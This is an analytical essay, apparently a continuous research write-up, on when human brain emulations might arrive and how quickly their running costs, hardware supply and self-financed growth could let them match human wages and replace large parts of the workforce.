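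For emulations, the rule holds only if something other than hardware causes the delay. It fails in Sandberg's exponential variant of 2014, where emulations arrive in the next century with little overshoot because computers improve slowly. Even in the main version, emulations tend to arrive later when hardware is the last requirement to be met, which Sandberg attributes partly to his assumption that scanning research starts within 30 years. The calendar date is therefore a poor guide to the price. The time between the first affordable hardware and the last missing piece of science is a better one.

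### How much warning would there be?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in his book *Superintelligence* that the order of arrival affects how much warning people get before emulations arrive, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of the book.

Sandberg explains that if hardware is the last requirement to be met, researchers will emulate smaller animals first, and everyone will see that the method works while the human brain is still too large for any computer. If neuroscience is last, the field may seem to make no progress for so long that nobody thinks it worth watching, and then succeed suddenly.

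A participant in the reading group compared developing emulation to picking a lock. Technology usually improves in small steps because people have to design each improvement, but emulation would copy a design that already exists. If an advanced civilisation kept its machines in a locked store nearby, slow progress in lock-picking would produce nothing useful until the door opened. Another participant replied that there is a continuum between copying a brain in detail and borrowing its principles. Partial understanding could be useful, so there might be more visible steps along the way than the comparison suggests.

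Scanning might also give some warning, even if neuroscience is last. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, argues that a team would almost certainly want to complete at least one mouse brain before attempting a human one. It also estimates that scanning a human brain within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and well over a thousand workers, which would be hard to keep secret.

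A finished human scan in storage could remove that delay, but only if it recorded the right things. If modellers make a breakthrough but find that they need the position of some protein that the technicians never stained, they will have to scan another brain before they can build an emulation.

### Which ingredient is furthest behind in 2026?

Of the things an emulation needs, hardware is the closest to ready. One supercomputer already has enough memory for an emulation, and the memo estimates that all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the shortage of data for brain models as a more fundamental limitation than hardware.

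Scanning is much further behind, though mostly for lack of money and labour. The memo estimates that scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until the synapses are visible under light microscopes. Combining it with the fastest available optics might reduce this to 16,000 microscope-years and about $4 billion, but nobody has yet done so at the necessary resolution.

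Turning the images into a wiring diagram is currently the larger job. Experts working on a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent over three and a half hours correcting the reconstruction of each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. Software is quickly reducing this work. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 in the first worm diagram to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Researchers quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* expect a complete mouse diagram to take another 10 to 15 years.

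The best evidence that neuroscience is further behind than scanning or hardware is the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had its wiring diagram for nearly four decades, and any modern computer could run a model of so few neurons, yet nobody has managed a faithful emulation. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at the McGovern Institute, concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Worm research has had far less money than a human project would attract, so its slow progress may exaggerate the difficulty, but there is no comparable case in which modelling was ready and scanning was not.

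Learning is probably the hardest thing to model. Researchers would have to watch synapses for hours and days to find the rules by which they change, but the methods that show a synapse in enough detail destroy it. The memo treats these rules as the critical uncertainty and suggests finding them by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and examining them at set times. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed, but a million would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

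If a programme of that kind worked, neuroscience could be the last requirement met and still develop gradually. Progress would come from budgets and laboratory equipment, and outsiders could follow it, much as Hanson expects of scanning. The sudden insight he fears is more likely if the missing piece is a theory.

Two of the inputs to Sandberg's model now look out of date, and correcting them would make hardware the last to arrive less often. The level of detail he thought most likely needs about 10²² operations per second by the roadmap's figures, about 700 times more than the detailed case of Zanichelli and colleagues. Twelve of the 30 years in which serious scanning research might begin have also passed without a complete map of even a mouse brain. A third assumption, the omission of memory, errs in the other direction. Sandberg left memory out because he expected there to be enough of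 it many years before there was enough processing power, but memory now accounts for most of the price, so an overhang in processors would not make emulations cheap if memory stayed expensive.

### How long a delay would make the first emulation cheap?

Hardware can be ready first and still be too expensive for ordinary work. A suitable supercomputer costs about $600 million, so the overshoot would be roughly 0.0017 if the scan and the models existed today. That is within the range Sandberg gives for cases where hardware is the last requirement to be met, although the science is actually last. To reach an overshoot of 1, the price would have to fall 600-fold, to about $1 million, which would take a little more than nine halvings.

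Schons's optimistic guess for the first human emulation was the late 2040s. The table below shows what an hour of thought would cost in 2048 if today's price of $8,000 to $40,000 fell at each of three hypothetical rates.

| Running cost halves every | Total fall by 2048 | Price per hour of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2,000-fold | $4–$20 |
| 3 years | 160-fold | $50–$250 |
| 5 years | 21-fold | $380–$1,900 |

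At the fastest rate, the first emulation in rich countries would cost less than most workers there from the start. At the slowest rate, it would cost several times as much as a senior professional. Another 20 years of delay would bring that price down to between $24 and $118.

The first working emulation may cost more than these figures, because its makers may not know which details they can leave out. In Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), a project first seeks as much fidelity as it can afford, and Hanson says in the discussion below the post that the first emulation will probably have more detail than it needs. Sandberg's scenarios exclude this possibility, since every project in them simulates exactly the detail required. A team that had waited decades for a breakthrough might use much of its cheap computing power to simulate chemistry that turned out not to matter. This expensive phase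 could be brief, because the hardware for a simpler version would already be on sale.

The sooner the first emulation arrives, the more likely a costly phase becomes, because computers will have had less time to get cheaper. The memo predicts that AI will be able to do what human researchers do within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. It estimates that such AI might then need only about a year to produce a human emulation, or six months in a very optimistic case. If the first emulation arrived in 2031, an hour of its thought would cost between $1,400 and $7,000, even if running costs had halved every two years.

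## How fast would the running cost fall below human wages?

If an emulation starts at a cost of C per hour of thought, and the cost halves every h years, it reaches a wage of w after

years to break-even = h × log₂(C / w).

The number of times the cost must halve to match the wage is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. At the hardware prices assumed so far, an hour of emulated thought would cost $8,000 to $40,000, which is 40 to 200 times a senior professional's hourly wage of $200. The cost would therefore have to halve 5.3 to 7.6 times. That would take 13 to 19 years if it halved every 2.5 years, or about three to four years if it halved every six months.

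An error in the starting cost changes the forecast less than an error in the halving time, h. If the first emulation costs twice as much as expected, the wait grows by one halving time, whereas if h is twice as long as expected, the wait doubles.

### Does cost fall with time or with production?

In its popular form, Moore's law is that the cost of computing falls at a steady rate over time. If it holds, computing that costs C today will cost C × 2^(−t/h) after t years, where h is the number of years the cost takes to halve. The cost then depends only on time, so buyers can't make it fall faster.

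Wright's law ties the cost to production instead. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, reported in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time cumulative production doubled. In general, when cumulative production grows from Q₀ to Q, the cost becomes

C × (Q / Q₀)^(−b),

where b measures how fast the makers learn. The date doesn't appear in the formula, so a factory that stopped producing would also stop getting cheaper.

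Suppose that b is 0.4, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 24 per cent, and that cumulative production doubles every year. The cost then halves every 2.5 years, as it would under a Moore's law with that halving time. While production grows steadily, the two laws fit price records equally well. Their predictions differ only when orders surge, as this hypothetical example shows for a 40-fold gap.

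| Growth of cumulative production | Wait under Moore's law | Wait under Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 13.3 years | 13.3 years |
| Rises eightfold in the first year, then doubles every year | 13.3 years | 11.3 years |
| Rises eightfold every year | 13.3 years | 4.4 years |

Under Wright's law, cumulative production has to grow about ten-thousandfold in all three cases, and a surge only makes that growth happen sooner. That is a lot of growth for an industry that is already large. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, so ten thousand times as much computing power could run about 20 million.

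Production of a computer designed specially for emulation would start near zero, so its first doublings would come quickly. But only the new parts of the design would benefit, because the processors and memory chips would probably be similar to ones that manufacturers have made for decades.

Hardly anyone would buy emulations for ordinary work until their running cost fell to the level of human wages. Early orders for the chips would therefore have to come from investors betting on the technology or from other users of the same chips, such as AI companies, whose orders have already surged.

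### How fast AI chips have improved

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, found that performance per dollar spent on AI chips rose by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, after adjusting for inflation. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. An older Epoch AI study of graphics processors found a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

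Performance per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Existing chips hardly became cheaper. The price of an H100 fell from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. An emulation's owner would therefore get most of the savings by replacing the hardware every few years.

These figures measure peak performance, which modern AI chips reach with the dense-block circuits that brain models cannot use. Brain models also need memory more than arithmetic, and memory has improved much more slowly.

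Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, fitted growth curves to 102 processors that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. Arithmetic per dollar at 32-bit precision grew by 31 per cent a year, so its cost halved every 2.5 years. This overstates the gain for brain models, because the team switched to measuring the dense-block circuits once Nvidia offered them at that precision. Memory per dollar grew by only 9 per cent a year, so its cost halved every eight years. The memory on each chip grew by 23 per cent a year, but chip prices rose by 15 per cent a year and cancelled most of the gain.

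The table applies the formula to each trend.

| Trend | Halving time | Wait for a 40-fold gap | Wait for a 200-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips bought 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.7 years | 9 years | 13 years |
| Nvidia 32-bit arithmetic (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2.5 years | 14 years | 19 years |
| Nvidia memory size (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 8 years | 43 years | 61 years |

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory per dollar of each year's most powerful chip grew by just 5.8 per cent a year. At that rate, the waits would be 65 and 94 years.

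When hardware improves this slowly, rising wages noticeably shorten the wait. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust prices for inflation, so their prices should be compared with wages in current dollars. If those wages rise by 3 per cent a year, the 43 to 61 years in the bottom row become 32 to 46.

If running costs follow the memory trend and halve every eight years, an hour of thought would still cost between $1,200 and $6,000 in 2048. So even if neuroscience delayed the first emulation by two decades, emulations would not be cheap from the start.

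The online essay *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* gives a much more optimistic reading of the record. It fits one curve to the price of computing since 1900, across several kinds of machine. On that curve the doubling time keeps shrinking and is now about 0.93 years, which would close the gap in five to seven years or less. According to the essay, other estimates are slower because each kind of machine follows an S-shaped curve, so a study of graphics processors alone misses the jump to whatever replaces them. That is a fair warning about forecasts that run for decades. But the short doubling time depends on a successor to graphics processors arriving on schedule. The curve also describes the price of arithmetic, so it is weak evidence about the price of storing a few petabytes of synapses.

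### The memory shortage of 2026

In the short run, a surge of orders can push prices up. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, from November 2026, gives figures from the analyst firm Counterpoint Research for DRAM, the working memory in nearly all computers. In the third quarter, DRAM makers' revenue was 369 per cent higher than a year before, although they shipped only about 4 per cent more memory. The average price had so risen about 4.5-fold, enough to reverse more than two halvings in price. DRAM that once cost 20 to 30 cents per gigabit now costs about $2.

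AI companies are the main cause. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will take 47 per cent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. TrendForce expects their total capital spending to rise by half in 2027. These figures imply that spending on memory will more than double that year, while spending on everything else will fall by about a tenth.

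Forecasters do not expect DRAM prices to fall soon. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to fall by 30 to 50 per cent for two to three quarters. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives quarterly forecasts for 2027 that add up to a further price rise of 8 to 31 per cent over the year. TechRadar reports that suppliers expect supply to stay tight into 2028 and beyond.

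Wright's law describes the cost of making a product, so none of this refutes it. Prices can stay far above that cost while factories are full, and Samsung's operating profit for the quarter was about $80 billion. Profits like that give manufacturers a strong reason to build more factories. Until those open, though, a rush to buy hardware for emulations would make each emulation more expensive.

Rents have risen too. The estimate of $40,000 per clock hour was based on a rent of $2 per hour for each H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October an index of actual rentals was at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At those rates, 20,000 chips cost $55,000 to $71,000 an hour. If the cost halves every 2.5 years, the increase adds one to two years to the wait. The rise may already be reversing, since The Information's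 *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply in November.

### Could a different computer escape the memory trend?

The eight-year halving time applies to memory that comes attached to an expensive processor. The emulation needs 20,000 H100s, which cost about $520 million, to hold roughly 2 petabytes of data. That much ordinary DRAM costs only $30 million even at late-2026 prices, so most of the money pays for processors and Nvidia's profit margin.

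A machine with fewer processors and more plain DRAM would save little at first. The arithmetic for one emulation takes about 9,000 H100s, worth $234 million, at human speed and five times as many at five times human speed. But the machine's cost would mostly follow the price of arithmetic, which halves every 2.5 years. A faster emulation also spreads the cost of its memory over more hours of thought.

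If the owner runs the machine at five times human speed for four years, the hardware alone costs about $6,800 per hour of thought today. If the price of DRAM returned to 25 cents per gigabit and stayed there, the hourly cost would fall to $200 after about 13 years. If DRAM stayed at $1.90 per gigabit, it would take about 20 years, because the memory alone would cost $170 per hour of thought.

These waits are close to the 13 to 19 years that the arithmetic trend gives, and much shorter than the 43 to 61 years for memory on Nvidia's chips. The calculation assumes that ordinary DRAM, which is slower than the H100's memory, could keep up with an emulation running at five times human speed. Nobody has built such a machine at the necessary scale.

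### Hanson and Yudkowsky on software savings

Better software reduces the number of chips each emulation needs, and the rate at which it halves the cost adds to the rate from cheaper hardware. If hardware alone would halve the cost every 2.5 years and software alone would halve it every year, together they would halve it 1.4 times a year, or about once every eight and a half months.

For the running cost to halve every six months, software would have to improve even faster. With hardware halving the cost every 2.5 years, software would have to halve it every seven and a half months, which adds up to a 19-fold to 69-fold saving over the three to four years before break-even.

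Hanson's 2008 scenario assumes larger savings than that, of several orders of magnitude, before the easy ones run out. He expects a few to come from important insights, but most from many small improvements. A thousandfold saving would equal about ten halvings of cost, or 25 years of hardware progress at 2.5 years per halving.

Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, disagreed about whether engineers could make brain emulations much more efficient without understanding the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared the problem to emulating a bird. Saying that engineers could make the emulated bird several orders of magnitude more efficient without knowing how it works is a much stronger claim than saying they could copy it. He thought anyone who understood the brain's software well enough to make it that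 efficient could write an AI directly.

Yudkowsky added that a technology able to cut costs a thousandfold without driving the emulations insane could also make them smarter. If he is right, cheap emulations with ordinary human abilities might not compete for ordinary jobs for long.

Hanson answered that he was measuring the savings from a first version that would probably contain far more detail than it needed. To remove the unnecessary detail, researchers need a way to test whether the emulation still works, which is easier than understanding why it works.

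Ethical concerns about testing cheaper emulations could slow the fall in running costs. Yudkowsky argued that simplifying a mind and checking whether it stays sane could amount to torture or killing. Hanson replied that experiments on a willing emulation, or on a copy of oneself, were not obviously unethical. If regulators agreed with Yudkowsky, engineers might have to cut costs in smaller, slower steps.

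Existing simulation methods partly support Hanson. A programmer needs the equation for a synapse to write an event-driven program, which skips idle synapses, but doesn't need a theory of what the brain is thinking.

But the $40,000 estimate already includes a 45-fold saving of this kind, without which an emulation would cost about $1.8 million an hour. Applying Hanson's full saving of several orders of magnitude to the $40,000 would therefore count part of it twice. A thousandfold saving from $1.8 million leaves $1,800 per clock hour, or $360 per hour of thought at five times human speed, which is still more than the professional earns.

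### What is left to cut

Programmers can't reduce memory use much further without discarding part of the brain. Recording one synapse's connections, type and strength takes roughly 100 bits, so 170 trillion synapses need about 2.1 petabytes, however efficiently they are stored. The unpruned model uses 3.5 petabytes, less than twice as much.

Pruning the weakest synapses could save more memory. A minority of synapses are much stronger than the rest, so a modeller might be able to remove between half and nine-tenths of all synapses and cut the memory 2-fold to 10-fold. But later learning may depend on strengthening some of the weak synapses, so a pruned emulation might hold a normal conversation and still learn badly.

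Even successful pruning would soon reach a limit, because the computer must also update the neurons. In the detailed model, updating them at human speed takes about 2,300 H100s, however few synapses remain. At $2 per chip-hour, that alone costs $4,600 per hour of thought, or 23 times the professional's wage. To match the wage, hardware costs would still have to halve 4.5 times, which would take 11 years at 2.5 years per halving.

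Simpler neuron models could lower that limit a lot. The least demanding common model needs about 700 times less arithmetic than the detailed one, and engineers could try it region by region, checking each time that the emulation still behaved normally. Hanson has this kind of saving in mind. The emulation would still need as much memory, however, so it would have to think much faster to spread the cost of storing its synapses over more work, and delays in sending signals between chips limit its speed.

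Another approach is distillation, in which developers train a smaller neural network to imitate a larger one. They could distil a whole emulation or replace one brain region at a time. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, the signals passing in and out of each would provide plenty of training data. Otherwise, the network would have to learn from what the emulation says and does, which contains far less information per hour.

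Imitating a person's next few seconds of behaviour is probably feasible. Imitating how their memories and opinions change over years is much harder, because developers might have to run the original emulation for years to collect examples. Each subjective year would cost $70 million to $350 million at the prices above. Developers would pay this only once, but recording ten years of a person's life at five times human speed would still take two years.

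Distillation weakens one part of Yudkowsky's argument. Developers already train capable AI systems without understanding in detail how they work, and a distilled emulation could be just as opaque. But a version of his conclusion still holds, since people who could compress a mind this way could probably also train an AI for the same job without starting from a brain.

On the present evidence, Hanson is right about the early savings, and engineers know how to make many of them before the first emulation exists. Yudkowsky's doubts apply more strongly to the remaining savings. Pruning might shorten the wait by two to eight years if hardware costs halve every 2.5 years. Any further reduction depends on whether a person's abilities survive with much simpler neurons, or in a trained imitation.

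### From $200 an hour to $20

Emulations reach break-even sooner in better-paid occupations, because emulating an accountant takes about as much computing as emulating a cleaner. The table uses round hypothetical wages and a 2.5-year halving time.

| Hourly wage | Halvings needed | Years to break-even |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 2.0–4.3 | 5–11 |
| $200 | 5.3–7.6 | 13–19 |
| $50 | 7.3–9.6 | 18–24 |
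| $20 | 8.6–11.0 | 22–27 |
| $2 | 12.0–14.3 | 30–36 |

Going from $200 to $20 an hour takes another 3.3 halvings, whatever the first emulation cost to run. That is about eight years at 2.5 years per halving, 20 months at six months per halving, and 27 years at eight years per halving, the rate for memory. A cheaper first emulation would bring every occupation to break-even sooner, but only a shorter halving time or a smaller spread of wages would shorten the gap between the first occupation and the last. If the first emulation cost less than $2 an hour, though, every occupation in the table would be past break-even from the start.

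Copying the best workers would bring some break-even dates forward. If a firm can run copies of an engineer who gets twice as much done as a typical colleague, an hour of the emulation's work is worth two ordinary hours, so it breaks even one halving of the running cost earlier. Emulations could also break even sooner on urgent work, because some customers would pay extra to get a week's thinking in a day and a half.

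Falling human wages could push other dates back. Professionals who lost work to emulations would look for other jobs and might drive down pay in those jobs. An emulation that was about to undercut a worker paid $50 might then have to compete with one who accepts $40, so its running cost would have to fall another 20%, about a third of a halving.

If Wright's law holds, early sales could also speed up later ones, because each emulation sold as a lawyer or surgeon adds to the hardware's cumulative production and so lowers the cost for the next occupation. With the learning rate used earlier, the fall from $200 to $20 requires cumulative production to grow about 320-fold. Emulation could drive much of that growth if it used its own type of computer, but its first few thousand sales would barely change the total if it shared chips with the AI industry.

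The bottom of the table matters because dominance means working more than half of all paid hours, and much of the world's work pays far less than $20 an hour. In poor countries, many people earn less than $2 an hour. Emulations could take over most office work in rich countries and still be too expensive for most of the world's jobs. They would then fall short of dominance unless they added more hours of new work than there were hours of old work.

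## How quickly could the hardware for millions of emulated workers be built?

Even when an emulation costs no more to run than a human's wage, the supply of hardware limits how many emulations employers can hire. If a worker earns $200 an hour and an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, an emulation breaks even when it needs 100 H100s to think at human speed. A million such emulations would need 100 million H100s. Running around the clock, each would work 8,760 hours a year, against about 1,800 for a full-time employee. Together they would do the work of 4.9 million people, or 3 per cent of the American labour force of 165 million.

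The world does not have 100 million such chips yet.

### Counting the chips

Epoch AI counts AI hardware in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's (*AI Chip Sales*). A Google chip that is 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100s. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 16 million of those were running, because new chips take time to install.

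The stock has grown a lot since then. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that in July 2026 more than 60 very large sites had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 per cent of all the AI computing in use. That implies a total of 44 million, but this figure is rough because some of the sites were still under construction. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would become 52 million at the end of 2026. The calculations below use 50 million, which is enough for 2,500 emulations at 20,000 chips each, the estimate for today's technology.

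| Wage at break-even | Chips per emulation | Emulations on 50 million chips | Full-time workers they equal | Share of US labour force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 100 | 500,000 | 2.4 million | 1.5% |
| $20 | 10 | 5 million | 24 million | 15% |

Letting emulations rest does not change these totals. An emulation that works only half the time has to run on 50 chips to break even at $200 an hour, so the same stock can run twice as many. It also doesn't matter whether the running cost fell because emulations needed fewer chips or because chips got cheaper, provided the whole stock rents for the same amount. At break-even, the wages that emulations can earn in a year equal the rent on the chips they use. Fifty million chips at $2 an hour rent for $876 billion a year. American wages are about $22 trillion a year, if they are two-thirds of national income, so even if every AI chip in the world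 ran emulations, they could take over only about 4 per cent of the American wage bill.

This is a problem for an argument Carl Shulman made in the debate Hanson and Yudkowsky published. Shulman suggested that a government could give an emulation project a large share of the nation's server farms. Since an emulation would by then cost less than a highly paid worker, he thought "many millions of copies" could run at once. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. If the American government seized the whole American share, about 36 million chips, it could run 360,000 emulations at 100 chips each. China could run 50,000. To run five million, the United States would need each emulation to fit on seven chips and cost $14 an hour, so Shulman's scenario would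 come well after the first break-even point.

Emulations would also have to compete for chips with AI companies, which use them to train and run models, and with social networks, which use them to choose what people see. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the supply. An emulation that only breaks even earns just enough to pay the going rent for its chips, so its owner could not outbid these users. Only emulations that cost clearly less than a human worker could draw many chips away from them.

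### Years to match a workforce

Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge of about sixfold in 2023. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports faster growth in the total stock, 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that average includes the early surge. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted growth of 2.25-fold a year from 2025 to 2027, combining 1.65-fold growth in chip production with a 1.35-fold improvement in the chips. That would raise the total from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. The forecast has been about right so far.

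Matching the hours of the American labour force would take 34 million emulations working round the clock. At 100 chips each, they would need 3.4 billion chips, or 68 times the stock at the end of 2026. The table shows how long building these chips would take if the number needed per emulation stayed the same. The last row assumes that the industry adds 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, that each dollar buys 30 per cent more computing every year, and that no chips wear out.

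| Growth of the stock | Wait at 100 chips each | Wait at 10 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 4.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 2.25-fold a year | 5.2 years | 2.4 years |
| Spending stays at its 2026 level | 12–13 years | 4–5 years |

If people kept all their jobs, emulations would also be doing half of the country's work at this point. If every emulated hour replaced a human one, half as many emulations would be enough, and that number would be reached about nine months sooner at 2.5-fold annual growth. At the same rate, matching the world's more than three billion workers would take about three years longer than matching the country's.

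To sustain growth of 2.5-fold a year, annual spending would have to grow about 1.9-fold a year after allowing for better chips. It would rise from around $1 trillion in 2026 to $7 trillion in 2029 and nearly $14 trillion in 2030, which is more than a tenth of current annual world output. In the 10-chip case, spending would reach about $4 trillion in 2028, by which time the stock would be nearly large enough. Whether the break-even is $20 or $200 therefore partly determines whether spending would resemble an investment boom or something closer to a war economy.

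Memory could make the wait longer. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed of an H100 but the same memory counts as two H100-equivalents, yet it holds only as many synapses as one H100. If spending grows by 70 per cent a year, as it recently has at the largest cloud companies, and memory per dollar grows by 9 per cent, the amount of memory added each year grows 1.85-fold annually. At that rate, a 68-fold increase takes almost seven years. However, measuring the stock of chips by arithmetic speed alone can also understate what it can do. Li found that the number of AI agents the stock could run grew 4.6-fold in a year when its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Nobody has made a similar index for brain models.

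### Emulations that pay for more emulations

So far the growth rate has come from the AI industry. Emulations could also finance their own expansion, because each one's earnings can buy hardware for another.

Payback time is how long an emulation must work before its net earnings equal the purchase price of its hardware. Call it P, in years. If the owners of N emulations reinvest everything, they can afford N/P new ones a year, so

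dN/dt = N/P, and N grows as e^(t/P).

The number then doubles every P × ln 2 years, or about 0.7 times the payback time.

Suppose that servers, cables and a share of the building raise the cost of an H100 from $26,000 to $40,000, and that power and upkeep take 50 cents of the $2 an hour the chip earns at break-even. The remaining $1.50 comes to about $13,000 a year, so the payback time is three years and the number of emulations doubles every 2.1 years. This is only 1.4-fold growth a year, far slower than the AI industry's current growth. If each chip also wears out after four years, most of the earnings go on replacements and the doubling time rises to 4.6 years. Emulations at exact break-even would therefore need large outside investment to become numerous.

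Growth could be much faster once an emulation costs far less to run than the wage it earns. An emulation that needs ten chips and earns $200 an hour brings in $20 per chip-hour, or about $170,000 a year per chip after power and upkeep. That pays for its hardware in under three months, and reinvesting the income could double the number of emulations every two months. The speed of growth depends mainly on how much cheaper emulations are than human workers, and much less on when they first become cheaper.

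Borrowing would speed up the loop, because a copy could buy its own hardware on credit, like Hanson's contract lawyer. James Miller, an economist who took part in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, similarly argued that a firm can raise as much as it wants on the capital markets if investors expect it to be profitable in the long run, even if a rival currently earns more. Shulman replied that this holds only if lenders trust the courts to enforce the debt and the government does not seize the technology.

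Lenders would also have to believe that the emulation's wage would hold up. On the figures above, the hardware for a 100-chip lawyer costs $4 million. If the lawyer keeps earning $200 an hour, it makes $5.3 million over four years after power and upkeep, which could repay the loan at up to 12 per cent interest with nothing left for the copy. If the wage falls by a fifth each year, it makes only $3.4 million and defaults even on an interest-free loan. The wage is quite likely to fall this fast if other lenders are financing copies of the same lawyer. At first, then, borrowing would work best where emulations were already much cheaper than people, or where a buyer had promised a price in advance.

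### A growth model with digital workers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put this loop into a standard model of a whole economy. Output depends on labour and capital, and people save a fraction *s* of it. Some of the savings buy ordinary capital and the rest buy digital workers, which can replace human ones in any job. With no technical progress at all, the economy still grows by more than 30 per cent a year if a digital worker costs no more than

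s^(10/7) × $150,000.

One estimate of the hardware cost per emulated worker is $15,000, based on Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a human brain and hardware prices when the estimate was made. At that cost, saving a fifth of output is enough, a rate within the range Western countries have achieved.

An emulation would miss this threshold by a wide margin when it first broke even. Its hundred chips, at $40,000 each, would cost $4 million, or about $820,000 per full-time worker if the emulation never rested. Even if people saved all output, they could afford only $150,000 per worker. If emulations instead broke even at $20 an hour, the hardware would cost $82,000 per worker, and people would have to save about two-thirds of output. Saving a fifth would be enough only if an emulation ran on about two chips and cost less than $4 an hour.

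The model describes growth of the whole economy, so it does not show that the number of emulations would grow slowly until then. Emulations could multiply much faster than the economy while they were a small part of it and outside investors were paying for them. In the model, later growth depends strongly on the cost of a worker. The growth rate is proportional to the saving rate and to that cost raised to the power of −0.7, so halving the cost makes the economy grow about 1.6 times as fast.

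Erdil and Besiroglu say their calculation leaves out, among other things, the price of robots for physical jobs and the effect of the added demand on the price of computing. They also estimate that the hardware that existed when they wrote could run at most 100 million simulated workers. That is 40,000 times as many as the number of emulations today's larger stock could run if each needed 20,000 chips, so we can't simply apply their result for AI to emulations.

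### Falling wages and dearer chips

Each new emulation makes the next one less profitable. In a model like Erdil and Besiroglu's, where labour receives 70 per cent of income, doubling the number of workers without adding capital lowers the wage by 19 per cent. Wages in a single occupation could fall much more steeply. Suppose lawyers earn $200 an hour, an emulated lawyer costs $100 an hour, and doubling the supply of legal work halves its price. Once emulations do as much legal work as people, an emulated lawyer earns only what it costs, so investors stop copying lawyers. They would turn to other occupations, where the emulations might have to learn the job first.

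A rush of buyers also raises the price of hardware, and if that price doubles, so does the payback time. Epoch AI reports that the cost of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and thinks the main cause was heavy buying by OpenAI and Anthropic. If emulations had also competed for memory during the 2026 shortage, much of their earnings would have gone to the manufacturers.

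Manufacturers could still reinvest that money in new factories. But they would decide how much to build, and chipmakers have reason to be cautious about factories that could stand idle if the boom ended.

### Factories, buildings and power

The doubling times above assume that new hardware starts work on the day its buyer pays for it. If it takes L years to arrive, the growth rate *g* has to satisfy

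g = e^(−gL) / P.

The table gives the resulting doubling times.

| Payback time | No delay | One-year delay | Three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.1 years | 2.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 1 year | 8 months | 15 months | 2 years |
| 3 months | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

Erdil and Besiroglu found that investment delays of a few years would reduce growth only slightly, but they were mainly asking whether an economy could grow by 30 per cent a year. Delays matter far more when the payback time is short. With a payback time of three months, waiting a year for hardware more than triples the doubling time. Emulations could be very profitable and still take about a year to double in number, because nobody could build the machines faster.

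The length of the delay depends on which part of the supply runs out. Finished chips can be installed quickly. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to do this in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year. A data centre can also be built quickly if its owner finds a suitable building and enough electricity. In 2024, xAI turned a disused factory in Memphis into the first part of its Colossus data centre in about four months. Existing factories can also switch from one product to another. Bogaart and colleagues report that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from one quarter to the next in 2026. So for a year or so, the supply of hardware for emulations could grow much faster than the chip industry as a whole by taking capacity from other products.

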